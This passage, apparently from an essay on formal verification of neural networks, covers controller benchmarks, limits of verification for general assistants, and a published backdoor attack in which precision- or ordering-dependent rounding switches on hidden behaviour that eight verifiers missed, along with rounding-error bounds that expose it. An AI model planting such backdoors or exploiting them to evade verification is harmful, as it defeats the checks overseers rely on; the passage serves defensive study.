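The evidence for verification is strongest for small controllers whose tasks define failure precisely. One benchmark in the 2026 competition combines controllers with a model of their environment, in networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables. The requirements, which include never leaving the safe set, must hold throughout a bounded state space. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 cases and refuted the other six. It also settled all 80 cases in a benchmark on the stability of neural controllers. AI is becoming useful for verification work too. Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote most of the tool Vibecheck in two months under two researchers, and Vibecheck came second overall with 3,108 problems solved.

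None of this defines failure for a general assistant. A braking controller needs a few inputs and a physical model, but for an agent that manages someone's correspondence, there is no short specification of the job and no small program that does it. For such agents, the proposal amounts to restricting where they may act, and how limiting this is depends on how many valuable tasks it excludes.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

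Nearly all the proofs above assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because $2^{24}+1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this in an attack. They gave a classifier of handwritten digits an extra neuron that computes such a sum, and used its output to switch on a hidden behaviour. The network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. In other versions, the behaviour depended on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware and software. One of these classified 98.11% of the images correctly when it processed them in batches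 of ten, but 0.11% when it processed them singly on the same graphics processor.

All eight verifiers tested, including one based on IBP and two from the CROWN family, missed the backdoor triggered by precision. They also missed the hardest backdoor based on order, although no test environment triggered it. The usual precaution of rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up does not help, because it guarantees only that the interval contains the exact real-number result, and the deployed program may return a different one.

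Szász and colleagues prove that IBP is sound for a deployed network if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the network. The deployed network must therefore always compute in one known order. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to limit. When the order is unknown, they suspect that finding the exact lowest and highest possible sums is NP-hard.

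A verifier does not need the exact extremes, however. By a textbook bound, adding $n$ numbers in any order gives an error of at most about

$$(n-1)\,2^{-24} \sum_i |x_i|$$

in standard 32-bit arithmetic. For $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ this is about 4, so an interval widened by that amount contains both 0 and 1 and would expose the backdoor. In an ordinary layer, where 64 terms might have absolute values that add up to 10, the extra width is about 0.00004. Later layers multiply it like any other uncertainty, but a small policy with a clear logit margin can absorb it.

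The competition faced the same gap. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another offered a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment and accepted it over a proof only if it met the specification exactly. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another system.

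For large language models, worst-case rounding alone can make the bounds useless. Some deployments store numbers in 8 bits, and in a common 8-bit format each number can be off by about 6%. If every error took its worst value, the intervals would soon contain almost any output. In practice the errors mostly cancel, so people who deploy such models assume that rounding errors behave like random noise. The backdoored networks show that this assumption can fail when somebody designs the weights to exploit it.
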